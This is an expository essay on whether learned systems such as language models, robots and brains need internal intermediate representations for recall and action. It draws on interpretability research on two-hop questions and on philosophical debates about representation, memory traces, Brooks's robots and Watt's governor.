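# Whether learned systems need internal intermediate representations to guide recall and action

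## Internal states, representations and three senses of "need"

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which training adjusts example by example until the outputs are right. Such networks now answer questions, write software, steer robots and play board games. Nobody specifies the steps they follow, so how a network gets from its input to any given answer or move is an open question. It may first form an internal state that stands for something, such as a country, a board position or a plan, and then work from that state, or it may produce the output without this step.

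Given the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model may continue with "Austin". A person who did not know the answer by heart would reach it in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Texas, which the question never names, its bridge entity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, takes these two steps or uses a shortcut, and found evidence that it does both at once. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a model that uses only a shortcut as "regurgitating", meaning that it outputs "Austin" without drawing on how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related.

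A network can use a shortcut even if the exact question was not in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and a network could link her name to that country just because the two appear in the same stretch of text, for reasons unrelated to the Olympics.

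### What a network computes between question and answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such model, gpt-oss-120b, which has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token in the prompt, the network looks up an embedding, which is a list of 2,880 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

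The prompt then passes through 36 layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the numbers at "is" can depend on "Dallas" and "capital" earlier in the sentence. The other part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next word.

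*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any point, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Information stays in it unless a later layer removes it, so layer 20 can use what layer 10 added. For example, an early layer could add a pattern for Texas at the position of "Dallas", attention could carry the pattern to "is", and a late layer could respond to it by raising the score of "Austin".

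The architecture does not require this. On the shortest route through a transformer, a token's embedding skips the layers and goes straight down the residual stream to the unembedding. This route contributes the scores *W*<sub>U</sub>*W*<sub>E</sub>*t*, where *t* is the current token, *W*<sub>E</sub> is the embedding matrix and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the unembedding matrix. The product of the two matrices amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". The embedding of "Barack" is an internal state, but it carries information only about the input word, not about any intermediate step between input and output.

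Mixing up weights and activations causes much confusion. The weights are the numbers learned in training. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of them, and once training ends they are the same for every input. The activations, or internal states, are the numbers that the network computes from those weights for one particular input, so replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt changes them. The Dallas prompt has eight words. If each is one token, the residual stream after any given layer consists of 8 × 2,880 = 23,040 numbers. Over all 36 layers that makes 829,440, or about one for every 140,000 weights. The layers also compute other numbers internally, but they pass information to one another only through the stream.

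A network can therefore know that Dallas is in Texas without forming an internal state that stands for Texas when someone asks for the capital. If it names the right state whenever someone asks, its weights must store that fact in some form. To name the capital, it may combine that fact during the run with a second one, that Austin is the capital of Texas. But the weights may also store a separate link from "Dallas" together with "capital" to "Austin", which lets the network answer without using either fact. Similarly, a person who learned the capitals as a song may know the geography but not use it when singing.

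### What makes an internal state a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation, but philosophers use the term more strictly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The paper also distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. In the Dallas case, the vehicle would be some pattern among those 2,880 numbers and the content would be Texas. A researcher can know that a network represents US states without knowing which pattern is the vehicle, or find a pattern that influences the network's behaviour without knowing what it represents.

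The most useful account of the disagreement is *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists who could not agree on one definition of representation. It distinguishes four aspects. An internal state carries information about a thing if it depends statistically on that thing. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the layout of the corridors is useful, but the texture of the walls is not unless the rat might climb out. The information is in a usable format if some later stage could plausibly read it off, which researchers commonly test by checking whether a linear function (a weighted sum of the activations) can recover it. The state is used if it affects what happens downstream. Its user is whatever process it feeds into, which in a transformer means the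 later layers, so "used" does not imply an observer inside the system.

Baker and colleagues use these aspects to define three levels at which researchers use the word "representation". At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The signal leaving the retina meets Level 1 for the identity of the object in view, since it must carry that information for the rest of the brain to extract it. Level 2 requires information that is useful and in a usable format. The retinal signal is usually taken to fail Level 2 because no simple decoder can recover the object's identity from it. But whether the format is usable depends on the decoder, and the brain that receives the signal evidently can recover the object's identity.

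Level 3 requires that the system use the information. Suppose a monkey watches a field of moving dots and has to report their overall direction. Various parts of its nervous system carry decodable information about direction and so meet Level 2, but any that have no effect on the monkey's report fail Level 3. Area MT of the visual cortex meets Level 3, because the monkey's decisions change when experimenters alter activity there.

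Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and the levels do not strictly nest. Researchers have long known that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, drives the snap at passing prey. That is a Level 3 finding, yet they still argue about the format of the signal and whether its content is "frog food" or "small moving objects". Causal effect alone is not quite enough for representation. A stroke may alter how a frog snaps without standing for anything, whereas stimulating the right neurons could make the frog hallucinate a worm and snap because of what the neural state stands for.

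Below, "representation" without a qualifier means something close to Level 3: an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. An intermediate representation is one whose content is neither the input nor the output, such as Texas when the input is Dallas and the output is Austin. This strict sense has the drawback of excluding states that become useful only after further learning. Unlike Level 1, it allows for misrepresentation. If a network formed its Texas state in response to "Tulsa", a city in Oklahoma, and then output "Austin", one could say that it had misrepresented where Tulsa is, and that this explained the wrong answer.

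Researchers do not always publish in the same sense in which they think. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some marked a higher level for thinking than for publishing, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that a paper may show only that information is decodable while its readers, and perhaps its writers, assume that the system uses it.

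### Representing a state and predicting what an action will do

A system that acts can have a state representation without having a world model. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a state representation if one can read its position on a floor plan from its internal state. To have a world model, it would need information that predicts how its surroundings change under each action, such as turning left.

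The literature does not use these words consistently. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, use "world model" for what is here a state representation and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their definition is helpful all the same, because it gives the idea of an intermediate step an exact form. They write the network as a function *f* from inputs *X* to outputs *Y* and cut it in the middle, so that *f*<sub>1</sub> leads from *X* to internal states *Z* and *f*<sub>2</sub> leads from *Z* to *Y*. The input comes from a world *W* through some process of observation α, such as the vacuum cleaner's camera. *Z* contains a model *M* of the world if there are a simple function *g* from *Z* to *M* and a simple function φ from *W* to *M* such that

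*g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*) for every state *w* of the world.

In other words, reading the floor plan off the robot's internal state gives the same result as looking at the room and drawing the floor plan. The requirement that *g* be simple is important because if *g* could be any function, almost any internal state would qualify.

This equation does not constrain *f*<sub>2</sub>, the part of the network that produces the output. Li and colleagues point out that *Z* might contain a perfect floor plan in a part that *f*<sub>2</sub> does not use. They therefore also require some aspect of the output, such as the vacuum cleaner's direction of movement, to be a function of *M*. Adding this causal condition corresponds to the step from Level 2 to Level 3.

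### Three things "need" can mean

The claim that a network needs an intermediate representation to name the capital can mean three things. Need in principle means that no system could answer such questions without an internal state that represents Texas. Causal need means that a particular trained network would fail if that state were missing. Explanatory need means that nobody can explain the behaviour without mentioning that state.

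A toy case is enough to pull them apart. Imagine a program that has to give the state capital for four cities, and that does so by looking up this table:

| City | Capital of its state |
|---|---|
| Dallas | Austin |
| Houston | Austin |
| Oakland | Sacramento |
| San Diego | Sacramento |

The program never makes a mistake, even though it is never in a state that stands for Texas. This competence therefore does not need such a state in principle. There is no explanatory need for one either. Texas helps explain why the programmer wrote "Austin" beside both Dallas and Houston, but as a fact about the world rather than a state of the program.

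A second program gives the same four answers using two tables. It looks up the city's state in the first table, writes the state into a memory slot, and uses the contents of the slot to look up the capital in the second table. Blanking the slot stops the program from answering. The program therefore has a causal need for the intermediate, even though the ability to give these answers does not require one.

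If the second program also has the four-row table as a backup, which it consults only when the slot is blank, it still answers correctly after the slot is blanked. The slot is therefore no longer causally needed. It is still needed to explain the program's behavior, because the program uses it to produce the answer on an ordinary run, and if someone overwrites "Texas" with "California" in the slot, the program outputs "Sacramento" for Dallas.

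Real disputes are harder than this partly because the competence seldom consists of only four items. Suppose a system must answer 20 questions about the state each of 1,000 cities is in, such as its capital, governor and official bird. A direct table takes 20,000 entries. With an intermediate step, 1,000 entries link cities to states and another 1,000 link the 50 states to the answers, for a total of 2,000. Adding a city then requires one new entry instead of 20. Many claims of need in principle are plausible only given a limit on the system's size or on the number of examples it learns from, so it matters whether the person making the claim has stated that limit.

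Even then, training does not always produce the compact solution. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports that, with suitably chosen training data, very small models can get stuck memorising the answers to two-hop questions one by one, although they would do better if they learned to combine the facts.

Correct answers therefore cannot establish whether a system has an internal model. Li and colleagues note that a table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe could predict the next board perfectly, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. They often care whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike those in the test, and two systems with the same score may differ in that respect.

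To find out which sort of system they have, researchers must look inside it. In probing, they train a simple model (the probe) to predict some property, such as which state a city is in, from the network's activations. In an intervention, they change an internal state during a run and observe how the output changes. A probe can show that information is present in a readable form, which is a Level 2 result. Evidence that the network uses the information, or causally needs it, usually comes from interventions. Neither method can show that a representation is needed in principle, because a network built differently from the one tested might work without it.

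## The case that recall and action require internal stand-ins

Some philosophers have argued, without looking inside any particular system, that internal representations are necessary. They start from a task and ask what any system that performs it must be like. The best-known arguments of this kind are about remembering, and about acting on things that the senses do not currently detect. A more recent one covers trained neural networks as well as brains.

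### Acting on what is not there

In the early 1990s, researchers such as Rodney Brooks were building robots that moved around without using an internal map, and some philosophers, including Tim van Gelder, thought that cognitive science might not need internal representations at all. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio responded in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They accepted that a robot can steer around a wall just by reacting to signals from it, but they considered this an easy case because the wall is there to be sensed. The tasks that the robots had mastered were not what they called "representation-hungry".

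A task is representation-hungry if the thing it concerns is absent or abstract. Something absent sends no signal at the time, because it is far away, past, future or merely possible. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin gives the example of someone buying beans today for tomorrow morning's coffee, which she cannot yet see. Something abstract, in Clark and Toribio's sense, does send signals, but the signals have no obvious feature in common. The pope's ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, and none of them looks like something that belongs to the pope. Clark and Toribio argued that, to treat them as a group, a system must bring "superficially very different inputs under some common rubric" and then use an inner state that represents the property they share.

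The Dallas question is representation-hungry on both counts. Its text does not mention Texas, and the spellings of "Dallas", "Houston" and "El Paso" do not show that the cities are in the same state.

Clark and Toribio's own example comes from macaques. When two of these monkeys fight, support from a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. It is therefore wise not to fight a monkey that one has seen grooming her. Macaques often do avoid such fights, even long after the grooming has ended. The argument then runs as follows:

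1. A macaque's choice of fights depends on who groomed whom, and on what a powerful female would do if a fight broke out.
2. At the moment of choice, the macaque can see neither of these. The grooming is over and the fight has not happened.
3. The macaque chooses well too regularly for this to be luck, so it must get the information from somewhere.
4. Since its surroundings do not supply the information, something inside the macaque must stand in for the past grooming and the possible fight.

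Clark and Toribio took the idea of a stand-in from the philosopher John Haugeland. He calls a system representational if it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present, uses a stand-in for that thing to do so, and draws the stand-in from a general representational scheme. Such a scheme can represent many things, so a macaque with a state for one grooming partnership could have similar states for others. Facchin points out that requiring a representational scheme makes the definition circular, because it uses the idea of representation to define representation.

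Clark and Toribio's conclusion is a provisional claim about what explanations need. They argued that nobody had yet explained these cases without representations, so it was too early to give representations up. They wrote only of a "prima facie" need, and said that they did not find a representation-free explanation of such behaviour inconceivable. Facchin notes that critics, among them Degenaar and Myin (2014) in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, have read the conclusion as a claim that representations are needed in principle.

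They also proposed that representation lies on a continuum with many degrees and types, rather than being something a system either has or lacks. A robot that keeps turning for a second after losing sight of a wall relies on an internal state to stand in for something absent, but only briefly and for one purpose. A macaque that kept track of all the alliances in its troop would be much further along the continuum. If they are right, showing that a network has an internal stand-in does not establish how much of its behaviour depends on one.

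### Remembering and the memory trace

A macaque that avoids a fight because of last week's grooming has retained something from last week. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in *Remembering* (1966) that all remembering depends on retaining something from the past in this way. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, calls their causal theory of memory the default view in contemporary philosophy, although philosophers still disagree about what the retained thing must be like.

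On the simplest version of the theory, a person remembers an event if she experienced it and now represents it because she experienced it. Martin and Deutscher thought this causal condition needed to be stricter. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, explain why with a series of cases about a man named Roger, who goes to a magic show and then loses all memory of his past in an accident.

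Suppose Roger's brain injury also makes him invent stories about his past, and one story happens to match the magic show in every detail. He is not remembering, because the show did not cause the story. This is why the theory needs a causal condition.

Suppose instead that Roger told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and that Lane tells him about it afterwards. This time a causal chain connects the show to what Roger now believes, but it runs through Lane, so Roger has relearned what happened rather than remembered it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the chain to run through a memory trace, an internal state that the person acquired during the experience and that is active when he recalls it. Lane may still prompt Roger with any number of hints, so long as the trace also helps produce the recall.

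Even an internal state is not enough for remembering. Suppose a hypnotist at the show left Roger highly suggestible, and he later accepts Lane's account for that reason. A state he acquired at the show then helps to cause his belief, but suggestibility carries no information about the tricks he saw. Martin and Deutscher concluded that the trace must supply the content of the recollection, and that it must be a "structural analogue" of the experience. They compared it to the groove of a record, which makes no sound and does not resemble a violin, but can reproduce the music because its shape varies with the music. Deutscher (2017) explains in *Memory* that the match need not be perfect, and suggests that people remember an event only as far as they retain an analogue of some aspect of it, and imagine or infer the rest.

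Ludwig Wittgenstein had questioned this picture. In *Zettel*, published posthumously in 1967, he asked why anything must be stored in the nervous system when someone recognises a man he saw years ago. He also imagined a person who makes marks on paper while listening to a text and later looks at them to recite it. The marks are not writing, and no rule connects them with the words, but the person cannot recite the text without them and falters if they are damaged. Wittgenstein thought it wrong to say that the marks store the text. In the terms used above, he had described a state that is causally needed for recall but does not represent what the person recalls.

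Norman Malcolm, a former student of Wittgenstein, developed the objection into an account of memory without traces. In 1963 he proposed that to remember a fact is to know it now because one knew it before, where "because" means only that one would not know it now if one had not known it before. According to Michaelian and Robins, he later complained that Martin and Deutscher had brought a scientific idea into the analysis of an everyday concept. Eddy Zemach similarly complained that a philosophical theory is no basis for claims about what scientists will find in the brain.

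The case of Roger and Lane is a good reply to Malcolm's definition. If Roger had not known about the show before the accident, he could not have told Lane, and he would not know about it now. He therefore passes Malcolm's test without remembering. To exclude him, a definition has to include a condition on how the knowledge survived. Martin and Deutscher also had a reply to the complaint about everyday concepts. They thought the ordinary notion of remembering was already "partly theoretical" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy from the end of their paper), so on their view they had not imported anything into it.

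Wittgenstein's example of the marks is harder to answer. Imagine two people who are alike in every respect until they hear different texts, and who later recite what they heard. If nothing outside them explains why their recitations differ, then something that persisted inside them must differ, and it carries information about which text each person heard. This assumes that causes cannot act across a gap in time, an assumption that Wittgenstein was willing to question but few scientists would give up. But the persisting state need not be structured like the text. One could in principle assign the marks to texts at random, as in a codebook, and the reciter would still succeed if he could decode them.

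Many defenders of the causal theory no longer insist on likeness. Michaelian and Robins drop the structural analogue from their statement of the theory because it depends on a disputed account of how mental representation works. The remaining requirement is that a trace be a distinct internal state with its own content. Sven Bernecker, who defends a modern version, allows this content to lose detail over time but not to gain any. Someone who once remembered getting a bicycle, for example, may later remember only getting a present. This limit may be too strict, since many memory researchers now think that people partly construct their memories during recall. Some philosophers have given up the causal theory for that reason.

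The obvious candidate for a trace in a trained network is its weights, because they persist between unrelated prompts and its activations do not. If the network can recall that Dallas is in Texas, its weights must differ from what they would have been had it learned otherwise. It is less clear whether this difference amounts to a distinct state. Facchin points out that each connection in a network typically helps to store many items, and that each item depends on many connections, so the weights do not map neatly onto the things they are about. Bernecker's version could allow for this, because he thinks a trace may be physically spread out as long as it transmits the content. But a trace in the weights is not an intermediate representation, and a network can have such a trace without forming an internal state that represents Texas when someone asks about Dallas.

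### Why a system cannot memorise the world

The argument that comes closest to filling this gap is based on the number of situations a system may face. In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) uses it to claim that any system that behaves adaptively must contain internal states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world.

A system could learn by trial and error what to do in each situation and record the results in a table. If the situations are images, the table would need too many entries. For example, a greyscale photograph of a cat might have 1,434 × 1,076 = 1,542,984 pixels, each with 256 possible shades. Two pixels can take 256<sup>2</sup> = 65,536 combinations, and *n* pixels can take 256<sup>*n*</sup>, which for the whole photograph is a number with about 3.7 million digits. No system could see more than a tiny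 fraction of these images, and the table would have no entry for the rest. Computer scientists call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Small animals face the same problem. A fruit fly has only about 5,600 photoreceptors, but these already allow far too many combinations for the fly to learn one at a time.

Image-recognition networks of the time managed with tens of millions of parameters. Poldrack attributes this to a match between the structure of the networks and the structure of the world. Nearly all possible images look like random noise, but images of physical objects are highly regular. Nearby pixels tend to belong together, a cat that moves slightly to the left is still a cat, and large objects consist of smaller parts. The networks he discusses have these regularities built in. Their early layers apply the same small filter across the whole image, and later layers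 combine the results. Such built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, let a network treat an unfamiliar image like the familiar ones it resembles. Poldrack cites Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), who argue that because of this layered structure, the number of parameters needs to grow only in proportion to the number of relevant dimensions.

When researchers looked inside the networks, they found states between the pixels and the label. One network had units that responded to dog faces, floppy ears and furry legs. Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo trained networks to name objects, without using brain data, and found that the early layers best predicted activity in monkeys' early visual areas and the late layers best predicted activity in later ones. In 2019, DiCarlo and two other colleagues used a network to design images for particular neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that made the neurons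 fire much faster than any natural image the group had.

Poldrack thinks these states count as representations because they also meet two conditions that philosophers often set. The first is that a representation must be able to function when the thing it represents is absent. By stimulating neurons in the visual cortex, experimenters have made mice behave as if they saw something that wasn't there. The second is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. A sceptic could say that the network's "gibbon" state means "a gibbon or a suitably altered panda", so the network made no mistake. Poldrack replies that the network's training objective was to classify objects correctly, and by that standard it made a mistake.

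The calculation about images is sound, and it rules out the table as a general model of intelligence. A table was merely wasteful in the earlier example about cities, but it is impossible for images. Ruling out a table of raw inputs does not, however, show that a system must form intermediate representations. Some of the structure that lets a network avoid the curse of dimensionality is in its wiring and weights, which are the same for every image. Poldrack tends to treat an inductive bias and an internal representation as two aspects of the same thing, although a network could have the first without the second.

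A very simple network can learn a task without intermediate states. In 1988, Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to tell metal mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. Facchin describes one version with no hidden layer, whose inputs connected directly to its outputs, leaving no layer in which an intermediate state could form. It still classified the echoes well, and it generalised to echoes it was not trained on, so it was not a lookup table. But this is only one task, and a fairly easy one. Gorman and Sejnowski also trained versions with a hidden layer, and these did better on new echoes. A network without a hidden layer can only add up weighted inputs and compare the totals, which does not work for harder tasks such as recognising a cat wearing a hat.

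Poldrack concedes that some habits may well rest on the kind of trial-and-error learning that a table describes. He also grants that even if all intelligent systems have representations, looking for them may not always be the best way to understand a system. In research on how the brain controls movement, he thinks models of how neural activity changes over time have taught scientists more. He is therefore arguing that representations must exist, while leaving it to be settled case by case whether scientists need them to explain a particular system.

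### When the surroundings hold the answer

Clark and Toribio's argument has a different weakness, in the step from the second premise to the fourth. The macaque cannot see last week's grooming, but it may still see something else that indicates whom to avoid. The step relies on an unstated assumption that when a thing is absent or abstract, the rest of the environment generally does not supply the information about it either. Facchin calls this the informational unavailability presupposition and thinks it is false.

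His main example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa Airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. She has no mental map of the city. She follows the signs to the train, gets off at the central station, takes the yellow metro line for three stops, climbs the stairs and sees the cathedral. If she gets lost, she can check her phone or ask someone. The cathedral is absent for nearly the whole journey, but she can get the information she needs from her surroundings.

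People arrange their surroundings so that they have less to remember. Experienced bartenders, for example, line up glasses in the order of the drinks. Some wasps leave a chemical mark where they have already searched. Robots with no memory storage have learned to solve mazes that require them to act on an earlier cue, because the cue changes how they position themselves relative to the walls, and their position then determines which way they turn. Even macaques may have visible cues to help them keep track of social relationships, since monkeys that groom each other tend to stay close together, and dominant animals often display their rank so plainly that an untrained person can see it. Facchin adds that researchers who study animals normally rule out simple associations of this kind before they credit an animal with a representation.

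The natural objection is that Benedetta still has to understand the signs. The word "Duomo" can't guide her to the cathedral unless she can read it, and she must also choose to follow that sign rather than another. Facchin replies that he is claiming only that her surroundings contain the information. He is not trying to explain how she uses it or to show that she has no representations. This is a fair defence, but it shows how narrow his thesis is. His examples seriously weaken the argument from absence but do much less against the argument from abstractness, because written signs themselves have varied shapes with a common meaning. For abstract things he relies on simpler systems, such as the sonar network.

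Facchin also has an argument that would work even if the presupposition were true. Most scientists who believe in representations think ordinary vision is representation-hungry, because a round patch on the retina could come from a small ball nearby or a large one further away. They think the same about movement, because signals from the limbs reach the brain too late to guide a fast action. If they are right, the simple robots of the 1990s, which saw and moved, had already performed representation-hungry tasks. Clark and Toribio had agreed that those robots did without representations, so the challenge would already have been met when it was issued.

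This is not decisive, because Clark and Toribio treat representation-hunger as a continuum. They can say that steering around a wall is slightly representation-hungry and planning next year's holiday is very representation-hungry, so success with the first is little evidence about the second. Facchin replies that his side has also offered accounts of pretence, imagination and mathematics. But he cites these accounts without defending them, and the two sides disagree about whether they succeed.

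Facchin concedes that some cases look very resistant to his approach, such as dreaming with one's eyes shut or recalling an event when nothing nearby has prompted it. He sets these aside as exceptional, which is fair, because he is attacking a claim about what is generally true of animals and people in their environments. For a language model, such cases are routine. When a model answers a question without access to documents or a search engine, its environment is the prompt. The eight-word prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas has nothing that points to Texas or Austin the way a metro sign would, so whatever else the answer depends on must come from the network itself.

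Clark and Toribio's argument therefore still applies to this kind of recall, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they wanted. The network must have retained something that links Dallas to Austin and must use it to answer. That could be a direct link in the weights, with no stand-in for Texas at any point in the run. If the model is allowed to write out its reasoning first, its situation is more like Benedetta's, because once it has written "Dallas is in Texas", it can read the state's name in its own text.

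## The case that recall and action do not require them

### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal models in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Earlier mobile robots, such as Shakey, worked in a fixed cycle of turning sensor readings into a symbolic description of the room, planning from that description and carrying out the plan. They also depended on rooms that researchers had set up for them. Jordanous (2020) explains that Brooks wanted to do without both the explicit representations and the engineered surroundings. Guided by evolution, he built his robots from layers of reactive behaviour, starting with the simplest.

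One of these robots, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an object, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. The middle layer made the robot wander by choosing a new random heading about every ten seconds. The top layer looked for distant places and replaced the random heading with one towards them. Because the lowest layer kept running, Allen would swerve around a chair on its way across a room even though the top layer had no information about the chair.

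*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes another robot, Herbert, which collected drinks cans. One behaviour drove Herbert up to anything that looked like a table, and another turned it to face anything that looked like a can. The arm started reaching whenever the wheels had stopped, which usually meant that a can was in front of the robot. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. These behaviours did not exchange any information about the can. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at the room again does not have to consult a description of it.

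Brooks's robot Allen may have had some representations. Its top layer kept track of how far the robot had actually moved, so that it could correct the heading after the lowest layer had pushed the robot off course. The resulting numbers steered the robot because they carried information about where the goal was. Brooks anticipated this objection. He was not happy to call such a number a representation, and wrote that one can interpret it only by looking at the processes that send and receive it. But the same is true of the numbers in any computer program, including one that draws maps. Allen does show that a robot can cross a cluttered room without a central model, meaning a single description of the room that all its parts use.

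### A governor that never computes speed

Van Gelder's *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) uses the centrifugal governor as its example, which, unlike Brooks's robots, has no processor. James Watt used this device, already found in windmills, to keep early steam engines at a steady speed as the fire and the load varied. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on its end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam gets through and the engine slows down. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

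Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor that works in steps. The computational governor measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. It has internal states for the error in speed and the required change in pressure, which are neither its input nor its output. Watt's governor has no separate part for either of these and doesn't calculate anything.

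The following equation describes how the arms move:

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*

Here *θ* is the angle between the arms and the vertical, *ω* is the speed of the engine and *n* is a gearing constant, so *nω* is the speed of the spindle. The first term is the outward push from spinning. The second is the pull of gravity *g* on arms of length *l*, and the third is friction at the hinges, which depends on the constant *r*.

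Once the arms have settled, the equation reduces to cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute, so an observer could read the speed from the angle. Below about 42 turns a minute the arms hang straight down, and the angle no longer distinguishes one speed from another. The angle also matches the speed less closely while the speed is changing, because the arms take time to swing. While their angle lags behind the speed, they are already moving the valve and so changing the speed.

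Watt's governor keeps the engine's speed nearly constant, whereas the computational version could restore it exactly. Under a heavier load, Watt's engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine turns a little more slowly. Still, Watt's device shows that good speed control does not, in principle, need the computational governor's intermediate steps.

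### Whether the arm angle represents speed

Van Gelder made the stronger claim that the governor has no representations at all. He admitted that it is tempting to regard the arm angle as a representation of the engine's speed, and agreed that a representation is, at its core, something that stands in for something else. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), started from the same idea and argued that the arm angle fits it.

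Bechtel's main argument is that the governor's spindle and arms are there to turn the flywheel's speed into a position, because a mechanical linkage cannot use a speed directly to open or close a valve. Van Gelder had objected that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that they do not need to, because the system is so simple that most people see at once that the arm angle registers the engine's speed. Anyone who did not understand the governor would first have to learn this.

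Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other, and that because of the lag there is not even a proper correlation. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough. He thinks there must also be a user, here the valve mechanism, that uses the state because of the information it carries. He does not think the lag rules out representation, because representations can be late or wrong. He follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that what a state represents depends on its function. On this view, a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms, because there has never been a leak, still represents leaks.

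Van Gelder considered his deepest objection to be that speed and angle determine each other at every moment, a relationship he thought too "subtle and complex" for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something and also help to change it, and he seems to be right. When a driver brakes because her speedometer reads high, the reading falls, but the speedometer represents her speed throughout.

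Bechtel and van Gelder agree on how every part of the machine works, and they would make the same prediction about what happens if someone bends one of its arms. They disagree about how much a state has to do to count as a representation. Bechtel requires only that it carry information for a user. Van Gelder was mainly opposing theories on which a system stores symbols and operates on them in separate steps. Elsewhere, he and Robert Port wrote that models like his "allow plenty of room for representation", for example in the states that a system settles into. Bechtel is defending only low-level representations here, and he credits van Gelder's side with making researchers ask whether a given behaviour requires higher-level ones. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defends the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, but as an open empirical hypothesis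 that the steam engine example had not settled.

Even if Bechtel is right that the governor's arm angle is a representation, it represents the governor's input, so it is not an intermediate representation. Controlling an engine is also not a representation-hungry task, because the engine turns the spindle the whole time. The governor is therefore weak evidence about whether a model needs an intermediate representation to answer a question whose bridge entity is not in the prompt.

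### States that merely respond

William Ramsey thinks standards like Bechtel's are too easy to meet. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he posed the "job description challenge", under which anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what role in the system makes it one. A review of the book stresses that saying what determines the state's content is not enough.

Many of the states that neuroscientists call representations are what Ramsey calls receptors, which are states that a particular thing reliably causes. Examples are the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and the cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies. But a Venus flytrap also has a mechanism that responds reliably to insects and shuts the trap. If reliable response were enough for representation, the plant would represent insects too. Ramsey thinks that calling the mechanism a representation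 adds nothing to the explanation, which is just that the insect sets off the mechanism and the mechanism closes the trap. In his review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak explains that Ramsey would redescribe such states as causal relays and expects cognitive science to carry on much as before without talk of representations.

By this standard, the governor's arms are a relay. A hidden unit (a number that a network computes between input and output) also counts as one if we know only that Texan cities activate it and that it raises the score of "Austin". Ramsey similarly thought that theories based on neural networks mostly rely on receptors, and that cognitive science was therefore drifting back towards behaviourism, which explained what animals do by links between stimulus and response.

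If a representation is any state that passes information to something that uses it, then nearly every system with some mechanism between its sensors and its motors has representations, including the Venus flytrap. The claim that action requires representations is then true but uninformative. A stricter definition makes the claim more interesting but also easier to doubt.

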